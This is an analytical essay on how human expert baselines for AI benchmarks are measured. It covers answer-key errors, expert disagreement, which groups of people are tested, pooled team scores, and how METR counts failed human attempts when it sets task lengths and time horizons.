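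Correlations cannot flag a question that every model gets wrong, because there is no variation between models to analyse. Yet these are the questions for which *Cost-of-Pass* relies entirely on the human expert. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests models on statistics exams, reviewed by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys in a high-school exam and none in the other two exams, and concluded that the other reviewed questions were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question. However, checking only the questions that models fail tends to bias their scores upwards, because any wrong key that the models happen to match stays in place.

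### When experts disagree about judgement

Some tasks have no answer that a more careful check could establish. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten safety researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each group of proposals. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. The answer key for each pair is the preference of one researcher who reported strong confidence and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

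Before discussion, the researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Agreement reached 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers match the answer key 77% of the time.

The team calculated this figure from researchers' existing scores, without having anyone take the benchmark. For each proposal, they randomly drew a score from the two researchers who had rated it but had not discussed it with the key's author. They then checked whether the higher-scoring proposal in each pair was also ranked higher in the key. The two scores often came from different people, neither of whom had compared the two proposals. The check covered 85 pairs, so the margin of error is at least 9 points either way. A more direct comparison, using only pairs where another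 researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% agreement but covered just 50 pairs.

The 77% is less circular than the validators' score on Diamond because Baig and colleagues selected pairs by the confidence and scores of the person who supplied the key, not by whether other researchers agreed. But they chose these filters partly by looking at how much agreement each produced, which may make the figure slightly too high.

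If one proposal in each pair really is better, the 77% understates the researchers' ability. Suppose each researcher independently recognises the better proposal 87% of the time. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 77% of the time (0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13). In terms of the formula, 13% of the answers in the key are wrong, and the second researcher has a 13% chance of matching each wrong answer. A flawless judge would score only 87% against this key.

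But many of the disagreements involved no mistake. The team recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort the reasons for disagreement. In 26% of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal or didn't know of relevant earlier work. In another 11%, the text was confusing or it was unclear how far the proposal had to answer its prompt. The largest share, 44%, came from different expectations about what would work, or different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count, which better checking would not settle. The best model in the original study, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, 17 points below the human estimate. This gap is a difference in agreement with these researchers, which may or may not reflect a difference in the quality of judgement.

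### Report scores by how certain the key is

A single average doesn't show whether people lost marks on clear cases or on cases where experts in their field disagree. *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes grouping items by how strongly experts agree on the answer in the key and reporting a separate score for each group.

Their argument starts with answer keys set by majority vote. If three of five radiologists see a condition on an X-ray and two don't, another radiologist with similar training has roughly a 60% chance of matching the majority. An expert's expected accuracy therefore equals the rate of expert agreement. On 100 such X-rays, the chance that an expert scores 80% or more is about 1 in 60,000. If nine in ten experts agree on each item, the chance of scoring that high is 99%. Someone flipping a coin averages 50%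 in both cases, so an expert can look little better than someone guessing on the divided items.

The paper tests this on 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists set the answer key and three others supplied the human score. The three averaged 95% accuracy where the five had been unanimous and 63% where the vote was three to two. In detecting medical devices, they beat Google's Gemini 3 by 26 percentage points on the unanimous X-rays (98% to 72%) but by only 5 on those with a three-to-two vote (67% to 62%).

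Another of their examples is weaker. At detecting an enlarged heart, radiologists led Gemini 3 by 2 points overall and by 35 points on unanimous X-rays, measured by F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive calls that are correct. Only 3.7% of the 162 unanimous X-rays showed the condition, so the 35-point gap depends on about six images. The gap in accuracy barely changed, from 6 points on all X-rays to 7 on the unanimous ones.

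The paper's analysis of its second dataset, about 200,000 German mammograms, repeats the mistake of treating the label creator as the expert. The dataset had no separate human answers, so Elangovan and colleagues randomly picked one of the doctors' labels that had gone into the key and scored it against the key. On the unanimous mammograms, this simulated doctor scored 100% because every label matched the key. The resulting lead over the AI system doesn't show how often a new radiologist would have matched the key.

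The authors recommend grouping the results when overall scores fall below 80%, and reporting how many experts labelled each item and how many items each group contains. The threshold is a rule of thumb that they justify with two-option tasks. They also advise treating an adjudicator's decision as one more opinion, because another adjudicator might have decided differently.

When items are grouped by agreement, the unanimous ones tend to be easier, so an expert's 95% accuracy on them does not show how accurate the expert is on the whole benchmark. A unanimous panel can also be wrong. The hard items matter most for a cost estimate, but their answer keys are often the least certain.

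### How to check a key and rescore

Anyone who publishes a human score may have to check the answer key themselves. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the Stanford researchers, says in Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) that most people accept the need for more reliable benchmarks but are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. The audits above suggest a three-step procedure.

1. Solve the items again. At least two qualified experts who did not write the items answer a random sample of them without seeing the key or the author's solution. They have enough time to finish and can say that a question has no single answer. They should also attempt the items that no model solves, but only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the key error rate.

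2. Settle disagreements blind. When an expert's answer differs from the key, another expert sees both answers and the reasoning for each, in random order, without knowing which is the key. This adjudicator decides whether one answer is right, both are, neither is, or the evidence is insufficient. Some items on which everyone agreed go into the pile too, each with a plausible alternative answer, because experts can share a mistake. The item's author may reply once the verdict is on record, in case the author knows of a paper that everyone else missed. If the reply changes the verdict, the report gives both.

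3. Rescore everyone. The same corrected key applies to every stored answer from people and models, including answers that were previously marked right. Items with no single right answer come out for both groups. Uncertain items get a separate score, and readers see the original score, the corrected score and the key error rate side by side.

In the pharmacy example, this would give the mark to the colleague who answered 7 ml and take it away from the pharmacist who wrote 0.7. But the experts who repair a key cannot also provide the human baseline, because they too have created labels.

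## Choose which people to measure

The choice of people to test can change the human score by tens of percentage points. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave six university students 20 random problems from MATH, their benchmark of high-school competition mathematics. The students had one hour and worked by hand. A computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics solved 8 problems (40%), and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) solved 18 (90%). The other four solved 13, 14, 15 and 18.

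Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote that expert-level performance is "theoretically 100% given enough time", four years before *Cost-of-Pass* made a similar assumption. The medallist's result gives this some support, because both mistakes were small arithmetic errors and the students had only three minutes per problem. *Cost-of-Pass* allows 12 minutes for problems from the same dataset. But nobody tested whether the students would score higher with more time.

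### Five groups that share one name

A researcher could test the pharmacist who wrote the answer key, a colleague with the same training, the winner of a national pharmacy contest, a group of five pharmacists who vote on each answer, or the pharmacist who supplies that ward and knows the strength of every vial on it. A paper could call any of these "the human expert", but their scores would measure different things.

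| Who takes the test | What the score can tell a reader |
|---|---|
| Label creator | Nothing about ability if the same answers form the key; on a later attempt without the key, how consistent the author is |
| Qualified expert | How often one suitably trained person, hired for the job, gets it right |
| Top performer | Whether an AI system has reached the best level that any person has shown |
| Team that pools answers | What several people can achieve between them, for several people's pay |
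| Insider | How well, and how fast, the work goes for an organisation that already employs someone who knows the material |

Estimating the cost of a correct answer normally requires measuring qualified experts, because they are the people a buyer can hire. Testing a claim that a machine is better than any human requires a top performer, such as Garry Kasparov, who was world chess champion when IBM tested its computer Deep Blue against him. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts that match with research on language understanding, where researchers often estimated a "human baseline" vaguely and treated it as an accepted standard.

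A human baseline may also come from a more select group than its name suggests. SuperGLUE is a set of ten language tasks on which AI systems passed the human score years ago. For six of the tasks, its creators hired online workers, gave them a short round of training, and kept only those who scored at or above the median. The published human score on those tasks therefore measures the better half of the workers who completed the training.

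A single cost estimate can combine data from several groups of people. For GPQA Diamond, Erol and colleagues take the hourly pay from the experts who wrote and checked the questions, and the success rate from the label creators. The time, 35 minutes per question, comes from skilled non-experts who worked outside their own field with unrestricted web access. For GSM8K, they use a school tutor's pay and the speed of online workers under time pressure. Because the pay, speed and accuracy don't all come from the same group, neither estimate describes anyone a buyer could hire.

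### Measured scores

People have taken several of the tests on which *Cost-of-Pass* assumes near-perfect expert accuracy. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports how often online workers matched the answer key on its test of social bias. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, which collects published human results, includes a score for GSM8K and one from Epoch AI's human competition on FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics.

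Other human scores come from harder tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers laboratory methods and how to fix experiments that go wrong, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents the language model Beam, gives a score for human experts. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested five teams on a new mathematics benchmark with problems from olympiad to research level. *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (NDTV, July 2026) reported how many contestants had perfect scores at the 2026 IMO.

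| Task | People | Conditions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Annotators with at least a bachelor's degree | Passed a qualification exam first | 96.8% | General-Purpose AI Policy Lab |
| BBQ | Online workers, five per item | 300 multiple-choice items | 95.7% individually, 99.7% by majority vote | Parrish and colleagues |
| MATH | Six university students | 20 problems in one hour, by hand | 40% to 90% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
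| AIME | A student ranked about 500th in the United States | 15 problems in three hours | 13.9 points out of 15 (93%) | OpenAI |
| IMO 2026 | 666 contestants from national teams | Six problems over two days | 7 perfect scores (1.1%) | NDTV |
| VCT | Expert virologists | Questions in their own areas | 21.1% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| FrontierMath | 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, in teams | 4.5 hours, with internet access | At least one team solved 35% | General-Purpose AI Policy Lab |
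| Soohak | 25 people in five teams | 79 problems in 4.5 hours, with internet and software but no AI | Best team 38%, at least one team 50.6% | Son and colleagues |

Assuming perfect human accuracy on GSM8K and BBQ has little effect on the estimated cost of a correct answer. Dividing by the actual human accuracy, 0.968 for GSM8K and 0.957 for BBQ, raises that cost by about 3% and 5%, which on BBQ is less than a cent. The BBQ score is high partly because the templates were screened before release. Parrish and colleagues showed sample items from every template to five workers, and if fewer than four agreed with the key on any item, they edited the template and tested it again. The final score comes from a new random sample of items, but all from templates that had passed this screening.

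The available figure for AIME describes a top performer. If a tutor did as well as the 500th-best student in the country, a correct answer would cost at least $21.58 instead of the $20 in *Cost-of-Pass*, so the assumption of near-perfect accuracy is nearly right for someone that good. We can't infer much from this about an ordinary contestant. IMO contestants are an even more select group, since each country sends at most six, and about 99% of them lost marks. But a perfect paper is a much stricter standard than a high success rate per problem. Someone who fully solves each problem 90% of the time has only a 53% chance of solving all six.

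The virology result is the furthest from the assumption of near-perfect accuracy. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, yet other virologists, answering questions in their own areas, matched the answer key 21.1% of the time. The test gives no credit for partly correct answers. Even if a fifth of the answers in the key were wrong and the experts never matched them, their accuracy on the remaining questions would be only 26%. At 21.1% accuracy, a correct answer costs at least 4.7 times as much as an attempt.

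A related test on human pathogens produced a similar figure that is easy to misread. The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam's 61% with a "human-expert comparison point" of 31%. According to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, 31% is above the median expert's score. Each expert answered only a set of questions chosen to fit their expertise, while Beam answered the whole test. If some sets were harder than others, the median depends partly on which experts received the harder ones.

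### Teams that pool answers

Different ways of turning a group's answers into one score can give very different results. Suppose five people each have an independent 30% chance of solving each problem. The group scores 83% if a problem counts as solved when at least one person gets it right, but 16% if at least three must get it right.

BBQ used a majority vote, a method that a buyer can also use without knowing the correct answer. Combining the votes of five workers at 10 cents each raises accuracy from 95.7% to 99.7%, and the price of an answer from 10 cents to 50. This could be worth paying for when the task is cheap and mistakes are expensive.

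The 35% on FrontierMath and the 50.6% on Soohak are the shares of problems that at least one team solved. They don't show how often any of the people tested would succeed. On FrontierMath, no single team can have solved more than 35%, and the average team solved less unless every team solved the same problems. A buyer without the answer key also could not tell which team's answer was right. Forty people working for four and a half hours use 180 hours of labour.

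In Soohak, the best team, mathematics undergraduates with olympiad experience, attempted 38 of the 79 problems and solved 30. Another team, which included two IMO gold medallists, attempted 44 and solved 25. The five teams together solved 40 different problems, only ten more than the best team. Participants received $340 each, so the best team cost $1,700, or about $57 per solved problem. All five teams cost $8,500, or about $213 for each of the 40 problems.

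Son and colleagues report that Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to beat the combined teams, scoring 60.8%. But the model had one attempt at each problem, while the people had up to five, one per team. Extra attempts help models too. On the benchmark's full set of 340 hard problems, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 30.4% per attempt and solved 44.1% in at least one of three attempts. A fair comparison would either pool equal numbers of human and model answers or compare a model's single attempt with the average team.

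Some benchmarks mix these methods without making it obvious. On one SuperGLUE task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the human score of 80% is an average of individual scores, while the human scores on most of the other tasks come from majority votes. Declerck and colleagues recommend publishing every person's answers, so that readers can calculate the average, the best individual score and the majority-vote score.

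### Insiders and outsiders

People with the same training can still differ greatly in how well they know the material they are working on. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using real issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from an internal code repository at METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do. They recorded how long the maintainers, the staff who look after the code, took to resolve the issues, and then gave some of the same issues to outside contractors. Maintainers graded the results as they would any proposed change.

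The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A maintainer took 5 minutes to fix a program that crashed because a folder did not exist, and a contractor took 81. Both fixes earned the full score of 1.0. On a harder issue about a statistical method, the maintainer took 20 minutes and scored 1.0, while the contractor took 113 minutes and scored 0.25, which meant that the work still needed changes before METR could use it. Those changes would have taken more time, so the true gap on that issue is larger than the recorded one.

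Only four issues have times for both groups, and in one case the contractor worked on a slightly different version, so the range of 5 to 18 is a rough guide. Contractors were slower because they often had to learn the project's tools and methods before they could begin. One asked, "what is bootstrapping again?" The simplest issue for the maintainers, adding short comments to ten files, took them under five minutes and took a contractor 93 minutes.

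The contractor took 81 minutes to fix the missing folder and the maintainer took 5, so at equal hourly pay the contractor's fix costs 16 times as much. A company deciding whether to give the job to an AI agent or to its own maintainer should use the maintainer's time, although it excludes the months the maintainer spent learning the code. A company with no maintainer would have to pay for something closer to 81 minutes.

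The choice also affects how capable an AI system appears. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50%. A model that can just manage the missing-folder fix has handled an 81-minute task based on the contractor's time, but a 5-minute task based on the maintainer's. Kwa and colleagues found that the success rates of models from 2024 fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', and concluded that time horizons may correspond more closely to the work of someone with little knowledge of the project.

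Lack of context slows the contractors down, but their skill makes them faster. METR's baseliners have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Kwa and colleagues think they are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. Since "expert" can mean either skilled in the field or familiar with the particular task, reports of human scores should describe both the baseliners' skill and their familiarity with the task.

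Even people who estimate times for a living can overlook this difference. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, includes estimates of how long each issue would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. METR's contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues that annotators had expected to take less than 15 minutes.

Familiarity also matters for grading. When different maintainers scored the same work on METR's issues, their scores correlated at 0.88 to 0.91, compared with only 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. A study that saves money by having outsiders grade specialist work may add errors to the human score.

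### When few people are qualified

Scarce expertise limits how many people a study can test, and asking each person more questions does not make up for a small sample. The six students who tried the MATH benchmark averaged 72%. If they were a random sample of similar students, the 95% interval for that group's average would be about 52% to 91%. Giving the same six students thousands of problems would narrow the interval only to about 55% to 89%, because most of the uncertainty comes from which students took part.

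In a very small field, a study might test a large share of the qualified people, which helps if the participants are typical. Suppose a subject has 30 specialists and ten agree to take the test. The ten average 60%, but the other 20, who are too busy or too expensive, would have averaged 75%. The true average is 70%, and testing the same ten again would not reveal it. The measured average could also be too high, if people who enjoy hard puzzles are the most likely to accept. A study can at least report how many people it invited, how many accepted, and how those who accepted differ from the rest in seniority and field.

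Specialists may also know little about neighbouring subjects. For example, a benchmark might have equal numbers of questions from ten subfields and test ten experts, one from each. If every expert gets 80% right in their own subfield and 30% elsewhere, they average 35% when everyone answers everything and 80% when each question goes to the right specialist. The 80% figure suits a buyer who can identify and hire the right specialist for each question, while 35% suits a buyer who employs only one expert. The virologists scored 21.1% on questions from their own areas, so poor matching cannot explain most of their errors.

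Results on GPQA Diamond suggest how poorly expertise transfers between fields. PhDs recruited by OpenAI scored just under 70%, while people with or pursuing PhDs in other fields scored 21.9%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the lower score probably partly reflects how GPQA's makers chose the questions, and the real gap may be smaller.

The people with the strongest credentials may not score highest. In the Soohak study, a team of five researchers with PhDs in mathematics and computer science scored below the best undergraduate teams. Son and colleagues attribute this to the test's format. Each team had four and a half hours for 79 problems from many fields, or under three and a half minutes per problem, though its members could divide the work. Contest training teaches people to find short solutions quickly, and deep knowledge of one field helps with only a few of the problems.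 Son and colleagues also report that conditions varied between sessions and that people tended to avoid long problems full of notation, even when these were not especially difficult.

This explanation is plausible, but one team's result is not enough to confirm it. A study could test it by giving researchers problems from their own fields and a day to solve each one. Until then, the result shows how five researchers performed in a timed contest, which is a poor basis for pricing a research mathematician's work.

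### A scale from average person to top performer

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to put several of these groups on one scale. It used the "Rosetta Stone", a method from researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together, so that readers can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The Policy Lab entered groups of people as if they were models, using human scores from published studies.

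On technical and scientific benchmarks, average people scored 0.55, skilled generalists (educated people from outside the field) 1.54, domain experts 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest model in the database at the time, scored 2.81, between domain experts and committees. By this measure, AI passed domain experts in May 2025, and the Policy Lab projected that it would reach top performers around October 2027.

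The ranking of the groups depends on which benchmarks are included. The Policy Lab left out eight of the 38 because their designers had meant them to be easy for people and hard for AI. With those eight included, average people ranked above domain experts, because researchers mostly give common-sense tests to online workers and hard science tests to specialists, so the method has no scores for specialists on the easy material. When the Policy Lab filled some of these gaps with assumed perfect scores for experts, most of the expert groups ranked above average people again.

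The Policy Lab says its most immediate problem is a shortage of human data. Most groups have only two to four scores each, from studies with very different sample sizes, time limits, incentives and tools. The Policy Lab asks for experts to take easy and medium tests, and for average people to take hard ones.

The existing scores are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The level for domain experts rests on three scores. The first is MMLU's own estimate, not a measurement. The second, 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, apparently comes from the validators whose answers helped to select the questions. Only the third, 69.7% from experts recruited by OpenAI, is an independent measurement. The level for committees rests on two scores. One is the 35% of problems that at least one FrontierMath team solved, although the Policy Lab defines a committee's score as a majority vote or a team average. The other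 is how often finance experts agreed with one another, not how often they were right.

Top performers are represented by two individuals' scores, both 90%. One is from the top player on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, and the other is from the olympiad medallist who tried MATH. The Policy Lab lists the medallist's score under "MATH level 5", the hardest of the benchmark's five levels, but Hendrycks and colleagues drew their 20 problems from the whole test set. That makes the medallist look stronger than the evidence supports, while the one-hour limit and the ban on calculators make the medallist look weaker. The October 2027 projection has a 95% interval of May 2027 to March 2028, which doesn't include uncertainty about the threshold set by these two people's scores.

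## Count the attempts that fail

Even a study that recruits the right people has to decide how to count someone who works for three hours and gives up. On an exam-style benchmark, the missing answer lowers the person's score. On longer tasks, researchers usually want to know how long the work takes, and someone who gave up has no completion time. Averaging only the times of people who finished underestimates how long the task takes and leaves out the paid hours spent on failed attempts.

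METR's human baselines for software tasks illustrate the problem well, because METR reports how many attempts failed and explains why it excludes failed attempts from its task lengths. It uses those lengths to calculate its widely shared time horizons for AI models.

### How METR tested people

Kwa and colleagues combined three sets of tasks. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between a minute and 30 hours. One of them, writing a program that converts data from one format to another, takes about 56 minutes. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each meant to take eight hours. SWAA supplied 66 single-step tasks that take seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

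For HCAST, METR hired outside professionals to work in the same software environment as the AI agents, and recorded their screens and audio so reviewers could check for cheating. METR paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. On RE-Bench, people from the same pool had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could, and could use AI tools. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app built to time very short answers.

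METR also checked that every task was possible by having at least one person complete it, often a staff member whose attempt does not count as a baseline. A failed baseline is therefore unlikely to mean that the task was impossible, whereas it might mean that on a benchmark with wrong answer keys.

### What the success counts cover

On HCAST and RE-Bench together, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded (51%). On SWAA, 236 of 249 succeeded (95%). An appendix also reports 286 successes for HCAST alone, out of "approximately 460" attempts (62%).

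Both totals can be right if none of the RE-Bench attempts counted as a success. This is plausible because people on RE-Bench were trying to get a high score and had no target to reach. The remaining 98 or so attempts would be theirs. This is an inference, and the 460 may also include attempts that METR threw out, for example because someone used a forbidden AI tool. So neither 51% nor 62% is an unambiguous success rate, and anyone who quotes one should say which attempts it covers.

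The 95% success rate on SWAA partly reflects how METR chose the tasks. Its staff wrote 71 tasks and dropped those that more than one baseliner failed, leaving 66. Each remaining task had at most one failure, so the success rate could not have fallen below about 73%. People could also retry the fill-in-the-blank tasks until they got the answer or chose to skip.

### Why METR leaves the failures out

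METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so 2 hours and 8 hours give 4 hours, while an ordinary average gives 5. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. If nobody succeeds, METR's researchers estimate the length.

METR excluded failed attempts partly because it had too little data to use them properly. That would require knowing how the chance of success on each task grows with the hours worked, which takes many attempts per task. METR had about five for each of the longer tasks.

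The other is that many failures seemed to have causes that would not affect an AI model. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, who also works at METR, explains that staff matched people to tasks by hand, and someone might never have used an essential tool. People also got bored or interrupted. And because METR paid a bonus for each success, a baseliner could earn more by guessing quickly or dropping a hard task for an easier one. Kwa and colleagues saw people in the recordings give up on tasks that seemed within their ability.

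Rein argues that a success is much stronger evidence than a failure, because a success shows that a person can do the task in that time, while a failure has many possible explanations. But he accepts that a failure by someone with suitable expertise is some evidence that the task is hard.

Kwa and colleagues concede that their rule makes tasks look too short, because the people who finish tend to be the fast ones, while slower people run out of time or patience. The bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. It also makes models look weaker than they are. If a task rated at two hours really takes three, a model that completes it half the time is doing three-hour work but gets credit for only two.

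*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* illustrates the bias with two imaginary tasks. One takes 1 to 10 hours and the other takes 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful times look the same for both tasks.

| | Task of 1 to 10 hours | Task of 1 to 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| True average time | 5.5 hours | 50.5 hours |
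| Average time of those who finish within eight hours | 4.5 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Share who finish within eight hours | 78% | 7% |
| Paid hours per success | 6.8 | 110 |

The difference between the tasks shows only when failed attempts are counted. For each person who succeeds at the longer task, about 13 others work for eight hours and fail.

AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a related worry. Most people can multiply two-digit numbers by hand in a couple of minutes, and someone who has studied calculus may solve a simple differential equation just as fast. METR's rule would give both tasks the same length, though far fewer people can do the second. Rein replied that METR wants to separate how long a task takes from how much expertise it needs, because models often have the expertise and still fail at long tasks. This is a fair choice for studying models, but it does not help a buyer,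 who has to find and pay for a person with the expertise.

### A human time horizon of 1.5 hours

To find a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human working time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is 50%.

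Kwa and colleagues also applied this method to their baseliners and found a time horizon of about 1.5 hours. If a task's length were the median time for all qualified people, half of them would finish an eight-hour task within eight hours, so people paid for up to eight hours should have a time horizon of about eight hours. In the same paper, OpenAI's o3, which METR tested in April 2025, has a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Taken at face value, these results mean that a model had already overtaken the human experts.

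METR considers the 1.5 hours artificially low, mainly because its pay scheme encouraged people to give up. Its rule for task lengths also lowers the figure. If one person completes a task in an hour and nine others fail after eight hours each, METR rates it as a one-hour task and counts nine failures at that length. If the failed attempts counted towards the length, the same nine failures would be at a much longer task length.

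The recordings support METR's claim that some people quit for reasons unrelated to ability. But people did not quit at random. METR's pay scheme gave them a reason to leave a task when success looked unlikely or slow, which happens more often on hard tasks, so the decision to quit is some evidence of how hard the task was for that person.

When ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed human attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, models' estimated time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Attempts abandoned within minutes should barely change such an estimate, so many of the people who failed had probably worked for some time first. If the human time horizon rose by the same proportion, it would still be only about two hours.

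METR can reasonably exclude contractors who quit out of boredom when it measures how long a task takes someone who sticks with it. The reason for quitting doesn't matter when measuring the cost of getting the work done, because contractors charge for their hours whether they were bored or confused. The pay scheme does affect how well METR's 51% figure applies to other employers, since one who rewarded persistence might see fewer failures and longer attempts.

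### Treat a failure as an unfinished time

When someone gives up after three hours, we know that the task would have taken that person more than three hours. Statisticians call this a censored time and handle it with survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) accepts that treating failed baselines this way would increase its estimates of task length.

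Suppose ten people attempt a task. Five succeed, after 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours. The others give up after 1, 1.5, 2.5, 4.5 and 5.5 hours. The standard calculation, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, takes the successes in order and works out what share of the people still working finished at each one. Eight people are still working just before the two-hour mark, when one finishes, so an estimated 7/8 of people would need longer than two hours. Six are still working just before the three-hour mark, when another finishes, which lowers the share who would need longer to 7/8 × 5/6, or 73%.

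| Time of success | People still working just before | Estimated share who need longer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 88% |
| 3 hours | 6 | 73% |
| 4 hours | 5 | 58% |
| 5 hours | 3 | 39% |
| 6 hours | 1 | 0% |

The share falls below half at five hours, so the estimated median time is five hours. The median of the successful times alone is four hours, and METR's geometric mean would be 3.7 hours.

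The calculation assumes that the people who gave up would have finished at the same rate as those who kept working. This is plausible for someone called away to a meeting, but not for someone who was stuck. If none of the five would ever have finished, only half of the group would be done after six hours, and the median would be at least six hours. Reporting the median under both assumptions shows how much the estimate depends on the people who quit. The 0% in the last row is also based on one person, so the end of the curve is very uncertain.

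With only about five attempts per task, METR could not draw a reliable curve for each task. It could pool the tasks and assume that people's times vary by a similar factor on all of them. Even then, staff would need to record why each attempt ended, because attempts that end for different reasons need to be treated differently.

| How the attempt ended | When estimating task length | When estimating cost |
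|---|---|---|
| Time ran out | Longer than the time limit | Count the hours |
| The person gave up | Longer than the hours worked, perhaps much longer | Count the hours |
| The person submitted a wrong answer | Unknown; at least the hours worked, if the person could have found the mistake | Count the hours and the cost of checking |
| The person lacked a skill the task needs | Leave out if the length is meant for well-matched experts, and say how many | Count the hours if a buyer could make the same hiring mistake |
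| The software broke, or the person broke the rules | Leave out | Leave out, but report the number |

Correcting task lengths has much less effect on how fast models seem to improve. If one model has a time horizon of one hour and a later model has four, they are two doublings apart. Raising all task lengths by 40% changes the horizons to 1.4 and 5.6 hours, still two doublings apart. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues had warned that they might be underestimating the pace of progress, since the bias is largest on long tasks, but on this evidence the effect is small. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, whose quick times would make those tasks look shorter, and has asked METR for the data.

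### Hours per success

Labour per success can be calculated without survival analysis, by dividing everyone's total hours by the number of successes. In the example, the five people who succeeded averaged 4 hours, and the five who failed averaged 3. Together they worked 20 + 15 = 35 hours, or 7 hours per success. Counting only the successful attempts would give 4 hours per success and miss 43% of the labour.

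In the terms of cost-of-pass, C is 3.5 hours per attempt, R is 50%, and C/R is 7 hours. The same result comes from

hours per success = average successful time + (average failed time × failures per success)

Suppose a successful attempt takes 4 hours and a failed one takes 3. At a success rate of 50%, there is on average one failure per success, so each success takes 4 + 3 = 7 hours of work in total. At 20%, there are four failures per success, and the total is 4 + (3 × 4) = 16 hours. Dividing the average successful time by the success rate is an easy mistake. At 50%, it gives 8 hours instead of 7, because it assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones.

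Hours per success, 7 in this case, can be much higher than the time the task takes. The survival estimate is that the ten people would have averaged about 4.6 hours each if all of them had kept working and those who quit had finished at the same rate as the others. The other 2.4 hours come from people starting the task and leaving before they finish. An employer who can keep one engineer on the job might therefore pay for close to 4.6 hours, while a buyer who hires a new contractor after every failure pays for 7.

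Cost estimates should also use the ordinary average, because a buyer pays for every hour of a slow attempt. In an analysis from March 2026, METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts take a time within a factor of about three of the task's true length. With that much variation, the ordinary average is about 36% higher than the geometric mean. METR's task lengths would therefore understate the labour cost even if everyone succeeded.

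METR's baseliners worked 2,529 hours, almost all of them on HCAST and RE-Bench, and succeeded 286 times, so each success took roughly 8.8 hours of labour, including time spent on failed attempts. If 98 of the attempts were eight-hour RE-Bench runs that could not count as successes, the figure for HCAST alone is about 6.1 hours. Both figures average over tasks that take minutes and tasks that take a day, so neither is an estimate of the labour needed for a particular task.

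In a reply to the HCAST contributor, one of the paper's authors wrote that METR had spent over $150,000 on baselining. That is more than $520 for each of the 286 successes, though some of the money may have paid for attempts outside the study.

### Few long tasks have measured times

Failures have the largest effect on long tasks, where METR also has the fewest measurements. Rein told AXRP that long tasks need people with more specialised skills, cost more per attempt and end in failure more often. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the original 14, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

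For these estimates, METR's researchers draw on informal test runs, similar tasks and sometimes an outside expert. The HCAST contributor describes how this can go wrong. No baseliner completed the contributor's task, so METR based its estimate mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The contributor says they reported honestly but distrusts the arrangement. METR's dataset lists a longer time for the easy version of the task (18 hours) than for the hard one (10 hours).

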